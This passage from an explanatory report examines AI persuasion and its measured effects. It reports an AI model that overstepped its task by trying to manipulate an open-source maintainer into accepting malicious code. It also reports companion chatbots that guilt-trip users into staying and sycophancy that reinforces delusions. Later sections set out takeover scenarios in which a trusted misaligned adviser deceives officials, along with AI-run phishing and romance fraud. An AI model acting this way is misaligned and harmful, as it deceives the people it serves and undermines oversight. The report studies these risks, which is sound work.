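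When the researchers sorted participants by how their ratings changed, 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. Ratings vary from week to week, so some people would fall into this group by chance, and the figure doesn't mean that 23% became dependent. The difference between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm AI instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the pattern. If the conversations were also about emotional rather than political topics, it was one for every 11.

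Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version people became most attached to, and models had been getting warmer since 2023. A company that tuned its chatbot for return visits might therefore end up with one that seems friendly and wouldn't strike anyone as manipulative.

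Memory seems to matter less than warmth or repetition. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's AI remembered earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a questionnaire, and the third's had no personal information. All three groups felt steadily closer to the AI, at about the same rate. Giving the AI personal information didn't make people accept more bad suggestions either.

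Memory may change behaviour in ways people don't notice. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster when the AI had memory, although they didn't report being more open. This was one of many exploratory comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

After the five days, people whose AI had a memory and people whose AI had no personal information felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. Those whose AI used the questionnaire did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI working from a file of facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend. The study had no group without an AI, so it is hard to say how much of the overall change came from using one.

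### Companion services and alleged deaths

Companion services offer characters that act as a friend, partner or confidant, but many people use general-purpose chatbots for the same purpose. Before their experiment, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of these people used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% used a dedicated companion service.

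Some AI companions respond to a goodbye with pressure to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. About two in five replies used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly because people were curious or annoyed rather than enjoying themselves. It isn't clear from the replies whether a designer wrote the tactics into the characters or training produced them.

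The most serious claims about companion chatbots concern deaths. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after an intense romantic and sexual relationship with a character on Character.AI. His mother sued, alleging that the service had contributed to his death. According to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026), Character.AI settled several lawsuits in 2026 that accused it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide. General-purpose chatbots face similar allegations. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, and the company denied responsibility.

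A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the allegations are true. Chat records can show what a chatbot wrote to a teenager, but not what would have happened without it. Distress may lead a teenager to turn to a chatbot, which may then make the distress worse. The average effects in experiments on adults can't show whether a chatbot harmed a particular teenager.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced a buyer, which had bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company still faced private lawsuits and investigations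 by American states and foreign regulators.

The sale creates a new risk because a companion's records contain what people told it in confidence. Dupré reports that 42 state attorneys general opposed the sale of users' data, which they said included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. A new owner could still acquire years of intimate conversations that adults had with the service when someone else ran it.

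### Reinforced delusions

A chatbot's agreement can be particularly dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. If that person tells a friend that the neighbours are sending coded messages, the friend will probably express doubt, but a sycophantic chatbot may help decode them at any hour and for as long as the person likes.

The available rates are rough. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. At the same rate, today's 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 840,000 such people each week. But this figure includes people who were already ill and people whom the chatbot advised to get help, so it doesn't measure how many delusions chatbots cause or strengthen.

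Mrinank Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring reinforcement in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming that someone was being persecuted. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm, so training on those ratings is risky.

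Neither figure shows how many people would have stayed well without a chatbot. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare users' health over time with that of similar people who don't use chatbots. Sycophancy plausibly makes some delusions worse, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often.

### Advertising inside chatbots

Advertising gives chatbot companies the same financial reason to hold attention that social media companies have. OpenAI introduced advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The number of advertisers that had used the system rose from 20,000 in late August (The Information, *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*) to more than 100,000 by 21 October, when it was available in 89 countries (OpenAI, *ChatGPT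 Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Google also shows advertisements in its AI search answers, according to Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026).

The advertisements in ChatGPT depend on the conversation, so someone who asks how to sleep better might see one for a mattress. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the advertising system turns the chat into search queries and numerical summaries, which it uses to find possible matches. A language model also reads the chat and nominates candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that an auction then helps decide which advertisement appears.

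ChatGPT's answers come from a system separate from its advertising, so a company can't simply pay for ChatGPT to recommend its mattress. This separation is an important safeguard against advice with a hidden aim. The Media Online's *Advertising is coming to AI chatbots* (2026) reports researchers' concerns that sponsored conversations could damage trust and affect the information people get.

Separating the two systems doesn't remove the incentive to keep people chatting, because more conversations create more places for advertisements even if advertisers have no influence on the answers. A company could respond by making the chatbot more useful, or by making it more flattering and harder to leave. It is hard to tell which it has done from the measures that social media companies use, such as time spent and return visits.

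For now, the incentive to hold attention is weaker than on social media. A billion dollars a year from advertising is less than a dollar for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, although the figure is higher for those who see advertisements, which appear only on the free and low-cost versions (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*). The company also pays for the computing power behind each reply, whereas showing one more post in a feed costs almost nothing. Because subscribers pay a fixed fee, longer chats raise the company's costs without raising what they pay, so the company wants them to renew rather than to talk for as long as possible.

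### Why the harm may stay limited

Some people benefit from talking to a chatbot. In other experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on users' own judgement and had no comparison group, but it would be wrong to count only deaths to which a chatbot may have contributed.

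Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit, but they studied the general population. People with many friends have little loneliness to relieve, so an average could hide a benefit to the most isolated. The most worrying result for companionship is that people who discussed emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with a group who had only one conversation suggests that the political conversations improved emotional health and the emotional ones made no difference, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to that group at random.

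Companions might also improve if their makers aimed for support instead of attachment. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) describes a 14-day test of an AI built for emotional support. People's use of it stayed about the same throughout. Their average rating of its immediate helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second, whereas the appeal of the warm AI faded. A helpful conversation doesn't necessarily improve someone's health, though.

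Companies also risk losing users if people notice manipulation. In De Freitas's experiments, the farewell tactics that kept people talking also made them more likely to say they would quit. Users of the chatbot that slipped in political arguments for eight weeks were less willing to keep using it. The risk of losing users probably deters guilt trips and hidden agendas more than flattery, because most people enjoy flattery and may not see it as a fault.

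Developers have corrected some problems. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18 in November 2025. Both companies acted after their products had reached the public, and Character.AI had also faced lawsuits by then. Developers can reduce sycophancy when they measure it and accept lower ratings, but competition for users makes that harder.

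### Why this route needs no superhuman skill

Flattery doesn't require better arguments than a human expert could make. The model that learned to single out susceptible users had only eight billion parameters, and the one that created attachment in the British experiment was far smaller than the leading models of its time. Unlike a human flatterer, a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, at any hour, without getting bored.

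More capable models could still make the problem worse, because they might recognise susceptible users from subtler clues or hide their flattery better. Recognising subtler clues could also help them notice when a user needs to hear something unwelcome, so the effect depends on what the training rewards.

A sycophantic chatbot pushes each person further in the direction they already lean, whereas a campaign chatbot pushes everyone towards one candidate. If a sycophantic chatbot tells one brother he is right to skip the wedding and the other that he was right to choose his friend, their average opinion may not change, but they are less likely to make up.

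## Feeds and AI persuasion on one scale

A sycophantic chatbot can leave average opinion unchanged, but a feed or chatbot that pushes most people in the same direction will shift it. The formula in the first section estimates that shift by multiplying the share of people exposed, the effect on each of them and the share of the effect that persists. Experiments now provide estimates for most of these factors, and the rest have to be assumed.

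### Four cases

In the texting campaign mentioned earlier, 1.7% of voters responded. If every voter who responded had a full conversation and moved by 13.9 points, the average in the first two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average shift among everyone texted would be 0.017 × 13.9, or about 0.24 points. If 14% of that shift persisted, as in their follow-up, about 0.03 points would remain.

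The assumption about full conversations is generous. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at Vector Political says that only 10% to 20% of people who respond exchange 10 or more texts. If 15% of responders moved by 13.9 points and the rest didn't move, the initial average would be 0.035 points. Campaigns also choose whom to text, so the average doesn't describe the whole electorate. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the chatbot that supported Chris Taylor in Wisconsin targeted voters identified as undecided. These voters may be easier to move than most.

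The best figure for the feed comes from the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. About seven weeks after switching to the algorithm, users' policy priorities had moved 4.7 points towards issues that Republicans consider important, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 8.7. This figure is an average over everyone assigned to the algorithm, so it needs no adjustment for exposure. But it comes from the 24% of participants who had been using the chronological feed. If the algorithm moved the other participants by the same amount when they first joined, 4.7 points is a fair estimate for all active users. If it never affected them, the average is 0.24 × 4.7, or about 1.1 points.

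The chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* shifted answers to a yes-or-no question about a basic income by about 1 percentage point, which would mean 10,000 more people per million users taking the position it promoted. The margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero or almost as large as the estimate for X's feed.

In the last, hypothetical case, an assistant draws a third of its users into one full persuasive conversation, far more than any campaign chatbot has managed. The average shift across all users is a third of 13.9, or 4.6 points, which roughly matches the feed's effect.

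| Case | Share exposed | Effect per exposed person, in points | Average shift at first | Average shift about ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting campaign | 1.7% | 13.9 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| X's algorithm | Everyone assigned to it | 4.7 | 4.7, after seven weeks | Not measured |
| Stealth chatbot | Already in the average | Already in the average | 1, after eight weeks | Not measured |
| Hypothetical assistant | 33% | 13.9 | 4.6 | 0.65 |

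The assistant falls far behind the feed within a year only if the feed's effect lasts as long as people keep scrolling. This is plausible because users kept following the accounts they found through the algorithm, but the experiment ended after seven weeks.

The assistant could also repeat its conversations. In the first experiment of their framework paper, Chen and colleagues measured how quickly the effect of one conversation about immigration policy faded. After five weeks, 57% of the effect remained on an average of three questions, and a little under 40% on a yes-or-no version of one of them. If each new conversation restored the full effect but added nothing to it, talking to the same third of users every five weeks would keep the assistant's average between about 2 and 4.6 points. The average could be higher if the effects add up, or lower if people get bored. Weekly surveys during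 the stealth experiment showed no clear growth in the effect, but most participants heard the argument no more than twice.

### Why the figures are not strictly comparable

A point means something different in each case. In the conversations, it is one hundredth of the agreement scale. In the X experiment, it is one percentage point in the average share of a person's top priorities that were Republican issues. That share was 42.5% with the algorithm and 37.8% without it. In the stealth experiment, it is one person in a hundred changing sides.

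The people and the timing also differ. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned paid British volunteers minutes after a conversation. The X figure comes from Americans who had chosen to avoid the algorithm. The stealth figure comes from registered voters who had agreed to try a new chatbot for three months.

The comparison groups also differ. The control group for the conversations heard no argument, while the control group on X still had a feed full of political posts. The 4.7 points therefore measure the algorithm's added effect, and the total effect of using X may be larger or smaller.

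The stealth chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed some people towards a basic income and others away from it. A company that wanted everyone to favour the policy would waste some of its effort on people who already did. But the chatbot had a larger effect when it argued for a basic income (0.057 standard deviations) than against one (0.022), partly because arguments in favour were easier to fit into a conversation.

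Expressing the effects in standard deviations removes some of these differences. Switching on X's algorithm moved an index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one overt conversation about a basic income and 0.034 for eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The hypothetical assistant, with a third of the overt conversation's effect, would again match the feed at 0.12. On the yes-or-no question, however, the overt conversation moved people by 21 points, so the assistant would move them by 7, well above the feed's 4.7.

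The comparison is therefore rough, and uncertainty about the feed's effect makes it rougher. With an effect of 13.9 points per conversation, the assistant might need to reach anywhere from 5% to 63% of users to equal the feed.

### Which assumption changes the answer most

The next table starts from the texting campaign and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Average shift, in points |
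|---|---|
| Starting case: 1.7% respond and move by 13.9 points | 0.24 |
| The chatbot persuades only as well as professional canvassers (6.9 points) | 0.12 |
| A future chatbot moves each person by 20 points | 0.34 |
| 14% of the effect persists | 0.03 |
| Only responders who exchange 10 or more texts are moved | 0.035 |
| A third of people have a full conversation | 4.6 |

The result changes by a factor of about 130 between the lowest and highest assumptions about exposure, and by a factor of seven between the lowest and highest assumptions about persistence. Replacing a professional canvasser with a chatbot better than any yet tested changes it by a factor of three. The campaign would gain about 0.12 points from AI's entire lead over the canvassers, and it would gain as much by getting twice as many people to reply.

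Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, argues in the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that messages differ more in reach than in persuasiveness. The most widely seen digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Suppose an ordinary post reaches 1,000 people and shifts each person's opinion by a tenth of a point. A post that is three times as persuasive and reaches the same number of people has three times the total influence, while an ordinary post that reaches 100,000 people has a hundred times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the essay as a reason why AI's persuasiveness may matter less than its reach.

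The essay reviews evidence about past messages, so the pattern it describes may not hold for future machines. Conversations already extend the range of effects somewhat. One overt conversation about a basic income moved people about five times as far as the stealth chatbot moved those who heard its arguments. But the overt conversation also required much more attention, which people give less readily than a glance at a post, so the most persuasive formats may be the hardest to spread.

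The strength of feeds, by contrast, is distribution. A ranking system helps decide whether a post reaches 1,000 people or 100,000, but it doesn't improve the post's arguments.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues turned the same factors into dollars in their framework paper, which the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* published in 2026. Their basic calculation is:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of exposing one person ÷ increase in the share who support the policy**

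In their first experiment, some Americans watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower university fees that states charge their residents. Others discussed the subject with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later, so the researchers used 5 points as the lasting effect of each.

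They then adjusted for the difference between a survey and ordinary life. People pay less attention to an advertisement before a YouTube video than survey participants do, so the researchers assumed it would have only 1% of the measured effect, or 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per thousand views, each view costs $0.05, and $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 gives $100 per persuaded voter. For the chatbot, they paid for real attempts to start conversations.

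| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Lasting effect assumed, in points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the published range is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter. A "persuaded voter" here means one more supporter of a policy five weeks later, not one more vote for a candidate.

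AI's apparent advantage depends on treating the two methods differently. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's survey effect would remain in ordinary life, and got estimates from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest estimate, 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median estimate, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter.

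Chen and colleagues also assumed that the chatbot kept 100% of its survey effect, even though anyone who wrote a single message counts in the Meta figures as having had a conversation. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, its cost would rise to between $340 and $530. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited through Meta engaged less than the paid panel did.

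Chen and colleagues found in their later benchmark that newer chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign advertisement on the same issue, university fees. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, the range would fall to roughly $32 to $50. Choosing 14% instead of 1% for the advertisement changes the range much more.

AI also had trouble reaching enough people at any price. The survey panel had about 110,000 active American users, so AI conversations with all of them would win about 5,500 supporters. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win 21,000 supporters if the advertisement keeps 1% of its effect, or nearly 300,000 if it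 keeps 14%.

Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. In the unpaid Meta test, nearly 99% of the money went on getting people to start talking, so cheaper AI would barely reduce the cost of a campaign like this.

### What the averages leave out

Rare, severe harm barely changes an average. If a chatbot with a billion users convinced one in 100,000 of them of a dangerous delusion, 10,000 people would be affected, but the average belief among all users would rise by at most 0.001 points, much less than the initial shift in any of the four cases.

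The formula also leaves out how people influence each other's opinions. If every ten people who changed their minds persuaded one friend, all the figures would rise by a tenth. Friends might also argue them back to their old view, which would lower the figures. None of the experiments behind the four cases measured either effect. Persuasion between friends may raise the figures for feeds more than those for chatbots, because a user can share a convincing post with one click, whereas most chatbot conversations stay private.

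If two opposing campaigns text the same voters with equally good chatbots, the average shift could be close to zero. If one campaign has a chatbot and the other has canvassers typing their own messages to equally responsive voters, the campaign with the chatbot gains about 0.12 points. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if campaigns had equal access to AI, the companies that build the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for.

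The four figures also don't account for what AI persuasion replaces. A conversation with a campaign's chatbot might replace a misleading advertisement, an hour of angry posts in a feed, or time with no political messages at all. In the first two cases, a person could end up better informed, even if the chatbot is one-sided. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

The largest omission here may be the case of a company that owns both a feed and a chatbot, as Elon Musk's company does with X and Grok. Advertising the chatbot in the feed would probably have little effect. At the response rate in the paid Meta test, 0.9% of people would have a conversation, so the average shift across everyone would be about 0.12 points.

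A company whose users already talk to its assistant every day doesn't need to recruit them. If each conversation used 5 cents of computing and had a lasting effect of 5 points, each persuaded voter would cost about $1, not counting customers who leave in annoyance. The assistant would still have to get people talking about the right subject, and a feed could help by showing them posts about it first. Velez and colleagues estimate that the stealth chatbot would have needed 11 more weeks to reach as many users without the economics stories and suggested questions they added to their service.

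Adding the feed's 4.7 points to the assistant's 4.6 would be a guess. The two effects might overlap, because the same people may be easy for both to persuade. Or posts in the feed might keep reminding users of what the assistant told them, so its effect would fade more slowly.

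## Harms that deliberate AI persuasion could add, and what stands in the way

A feed tuned for engagement promotes an opinion only if posts expressing it hold people's attention. The owner of a persuasive chatbot can choose any goal, such as winning a vote on a tram line or selling a bad investment, and pursue it even if that means fewer clicks.

How much harm this freedom adds depends on who has a goal, how they would reach people and where their plan could fail.

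### Providers that steer their own users

A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience. To steer that audience's views, the company would have to build a position into the model's training or hidden instructions, wait for users to raise a relevant subject, and go unnoticed long enough to have an effect.

The best-known case is Grok's "white genocide" episode, mentioned earlier. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. For several hours it made remarks about the supposed genocide, and it told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim as real. A South African court had called the idea imaginary that February. xAI said the change was unauthorised, broke company rules and directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person responsible. It began publishing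 Grok's instructions and promised to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

The episode shows how easily someone with access can redirect a chatbot that millions of people use. Nobody measured whether any user came to believe the claim, so it doesn't show that redirecting a chatbot this way persuades people. The eight-week experiment with a basic income tested a subtler version, which users noticed less but barely changed their views.

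A provider would have a better chance with questions that users raise themselves. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar ballot measure expects an opinionated summary, so a slanted one wouldn't stand out. Published instructions help outsiders check for a slant, but not for one that comes from training. To find that kind, auditors would have to compare the chatbot's answers with those of other models.

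### Bought advocates and faked agreement

Wealthy organisations can already pay people to argue for them. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money, over more than a year, to endorse articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Most of their posts didn't mention a sponsor.

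AI makes skilled argument much cheaper. At the £140 an hour that the canvassers earned in the British experiment, a 14-minute conversation costs about £33, while running the model in Chen and colleagues' study cost about 5 US cents per conversation. A million conversations would cost £33 million with the canvassers and $50,000 with the AI. Most canvassers earn far less than £140 an hour, but even at a tenth of that rate, a million conversations would cost £3.3 million. *Artificial Influence* warns that if campaigns could buy persuasion from a commercial service, money might be all they needed.

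Buyers of persuasive chatbots would get arguments but would still need an audience, which sponsoring an influencer provides along with the posts. Opponents can buy the same service, so the advantage would probably be largest on obscure questions, such as a technical regulation, where one company cares a great deal and nobody has organised the other side.

Another way to use money is to make a view look popular. Suppose 50 residents send comments on the tram plan, 30 for it and 20 against. If someone adds 40 comments from invented opponents, support appears to fall from 60% to 33%, although nobody has changed their mind. *Artificial Influence* points out that people often misjudge how common opinions are and tend to conform to those around them, so making a view look popular could later win it some real supporters.

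Faking public support doesn't require AI. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and one student had generated 7.7 million on the other side. Many of the fakes used identical or nearly identical text, which helped investigators find them. AI could give each invented citizen a different history and writing style, and have them reply to objections.

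Finding such accounts is easier than finding out what they achieved. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026) traced the pro-Nvidia accounts mentioned earlier to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. In August 2026, X announced that it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, but only about 200 of them had posted against AI, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. Renée DiResta, who used to investigate such networks with data from the platforms, recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the platforms' technical evidence did not always establish who ran a network, what they wanted or "whether it accomplished anything".

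Officials who gauge opinion by counting comments or posts are the easiest to mislead. Surveys of randomly chosen residents are much harder to distort, because invented opponents can't be in the sample.

### Fraud at scale

Low response rates limit AI persuasion less in fraud than in politics. A political campaign that persuades one voter in 1,000 has failed, but a fraudster who approaches a million people with the same success rate has 1,000 victims.

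In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. An AI researched each person in its group and wrote them a tailored message. 54% of recipients clicked a link in the AI's emails, the same share as for emails by human experts. Ordinary spam got 12%. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than sending money, but the AI matched the experts with almost no human labour.

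Romance fraud depends more on conversation, because the fraudster spends weeks building trust before asking for anything. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with human operators over about a week of text conversations. At the end, 46% of the people talking to AI agreed to install a harmless app, compared with 18% of those talking to a human. The sample was too small to give a precise estimate, and installing a harmless app is a much smaller request than handing over life savings. Still, the experiment is closer to real fraud than a 14-minute chat about policy.

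AI can also help someone impersonate a person the victim already trusts. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of colleagues. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports that groups linked to governments have used AI to invent identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies.

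Fraud can fail even after the victim is persuaded, because the bank may delay the payment or the fraudster may lack an account that can receive it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the best defences against phishing also lie outside the AI model, in tools such as email scanners and browser warnings. Phishing is hard to block within the model because a request for a persuasive email often looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a thief.

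### A misaligned AI that people trust

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. It might need people's help, because people control money, buildings and official decisions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a small example in the summer of 2026. A model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its task and tried to manipulate the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, which is a form of social engineering. The incident shows that a model may try to persuade an outsider without anyone asking it to. It is not evidence of a plan to gain power, because the model was trying to solve the challenge it had been given.

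The more serious scenario involves an AI that its target already trusts. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI adviser has been right many times. The politician once ignored its warning about a bill and handled the bill badly as a result. The AI now says that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. Staff memos and a think-tank report support the claim, but the people who wrote them relied on the same AI. The politician has no special reason to doubt the claim, since much of the AI's earlier advice was surprising and correct. The essay argues that it would be "completely in your interest to trust what the AI says", so stubbornness would offer little protection.

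Governments are adopting AI. According to the essay, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. This gives AI access to officials, but it isn't evidence that any system there has a hidden aim. The scenario deliberately assumes that training has failed to remove such an aim, that different AIs work together and that nobody has taken precautions. If any of these assumptions is false, the politician has a better chance of learning the truth.

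### The case for extreme danger

People who worry most about AI persuasion usually expect harms milder than mass mind control. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk about persuasion tools, Daniel Kokotajlo expected "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". Collective epistemology is a society's ability to work out together what is true. Kokotajlo argued that even a modest decline would matter, because a society that reasons badly is worse at noticing and solving every other problem, including war and dangerous AI.

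Kokotajlo also expected persuasion tools to favour large ideologies, which have more money and data to improve the tools. The likely result would be fewer, stronger and more uniform movements. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend).

Beth Barnes, who wrote *Risks from AI persuasion* in 2021, put more weight on long personal contact. Existing persuasion is short of personalised time, since no campaign can afford to spend months with each voter. A companion or assistant could. Barnes defined several levels of ability and estimated the chance that each would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods:

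| Ability | What it would do to about half of the people who tried it | Barnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | Influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would, after some months | 30% |
| Assistant | Become their preferred source of advice and filter much of their information | 30% |
| Highly competent persuader | Become more trusted than their other sources for days, even after a warning that it might lie | 15% |

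Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". The essay argued that such systems could be possible within five to ten years, between 2026 and 2031, so it is too early to judge its reasons. Experiments have since shown that people can become attached to a warm AI, but nobody has shown that the AI can then change their opinions as much as a partner could.

In the worst case Barnes describes, people let only their own side's AI interact with their children, for fear that another AI would manipulate them. Societies could split into isolated groups that can't cooperate, or an authoritarian government could become almost impossible to remove. Barnes still judged the threat to be perhaps ten times smaller than that of misaligned AI seizing power in other ways.

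*Artificial Influence*, by Burtell and Woodside, connects persuasion to a gradual loss of human control. If machines held most persuasive power, "human beliefs may become highly correlated with those of machines". People would then believe what a few administrators wanted, or whatever made them more profitable and predictable customers. Burtell and Woodside suggest that public discussion could degrade seriously if AI became more persuasive than 99% of humans and spread without regulation. In typed conversations about policy, AI may already have reached that level. Public discussion has not degraded in this way, probably because typed arguments from strangers are only a small part of how people form beliefs.

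In the most recent version of the case, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that an AI "substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics" and better than the best diplomats at diplomacy might be enough for a takeover. It wouldn't need irresistible arguments or tricks that hijack the brain, because such politicians and diplomats have gained great influence with human skill. An AI with their abilities could also work in many places at once.

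This argument has some historical support, since Lenin and Napoleon gained control of whole countries without superhuman abilities. But both rose during war and revolution, and most of the ambitious, persuasive people who failed have been forgotten. An AI might be able to wait for a crisis or support several human allies in case some failed. Unlike Napoleon, it would also face other AIs and security services looking for it.

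After new evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, Linch is now somewhat less confident that superhuman persuasion will arrive before AI can do that research without people. If AI can do the research alone first, persuasion would be one danger among many from a much more capable system.

According to Tadepalli, Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that many people, possibly including himself, would be "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences".

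### What sceptics reply

Sceptics mostly accept the laboratory results but doubt that this kind of persuasion leads to power. Simon considers people's attention hard to get. Even with it, someone who wants to change a law has to persuade many people who have different interests, check each other's work and answer to voters or courts.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that what the person is asked to do matters. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Claude's success in raising money for Save the Children doesn't refute the prediction, because people often make small donations anyway. The romance-fraud experiment comes closer to testing it, but installing an app did the participants no harm.

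Rivals also argue back. A party that loses votes to an opponent's chatbot will criticise it, answer its claims and buy its own. Kokotajlo considers whether truth would do better if every side had powerful tools, but thinks it unlikely, because public reasoning seemed to get worse after the internet gave every side a voice. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, AI was about as good at promoting the theories as at refuting them, though corrections worked.

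Finally, a company that manipulates its customers may lose them, as the stealth experiment suggested. This risk restrains a company that needs its users' goodwill much more than it restrains a fraudster, who needs each victim only once.

### Which replies would survive much greater skill

All these replies describe today's AI, so a much better persuader could weaken some of them. Reaching strangers would still be somewhat difficult, because a message can't persuade people who don't open it, but an assistant that people already consult doesn't have this problem. A lack of trust protects people only until the AI earns their trust, and a more capable system would earn it sooner by giving better advice.

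Users' own suspicion would probably be the first safeguard to fail, since a skilled manipulator would give them less to notice. Outside checks are more durable. An auditor can compare a chatbot's answers across thousands of users and find a slant that no single user could see. A bank can delay a large transfer even when the customer is convinced it should go through.

Rival AIs would help if they were about as capable, had different aims and could reach the same people. According to the essay on misaligned advisers, they probably would not always be in a position to expose each other. Even if they did, an official who heard two AIs disagree might trust neither, or pick a favourite.

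Institutions that require several people to agree offer strong protection, but only if those people are independent. Suppose an AI needs every official on a panel to approve a plan:

| Chance of persuading each official | One official | Three officials | Five officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

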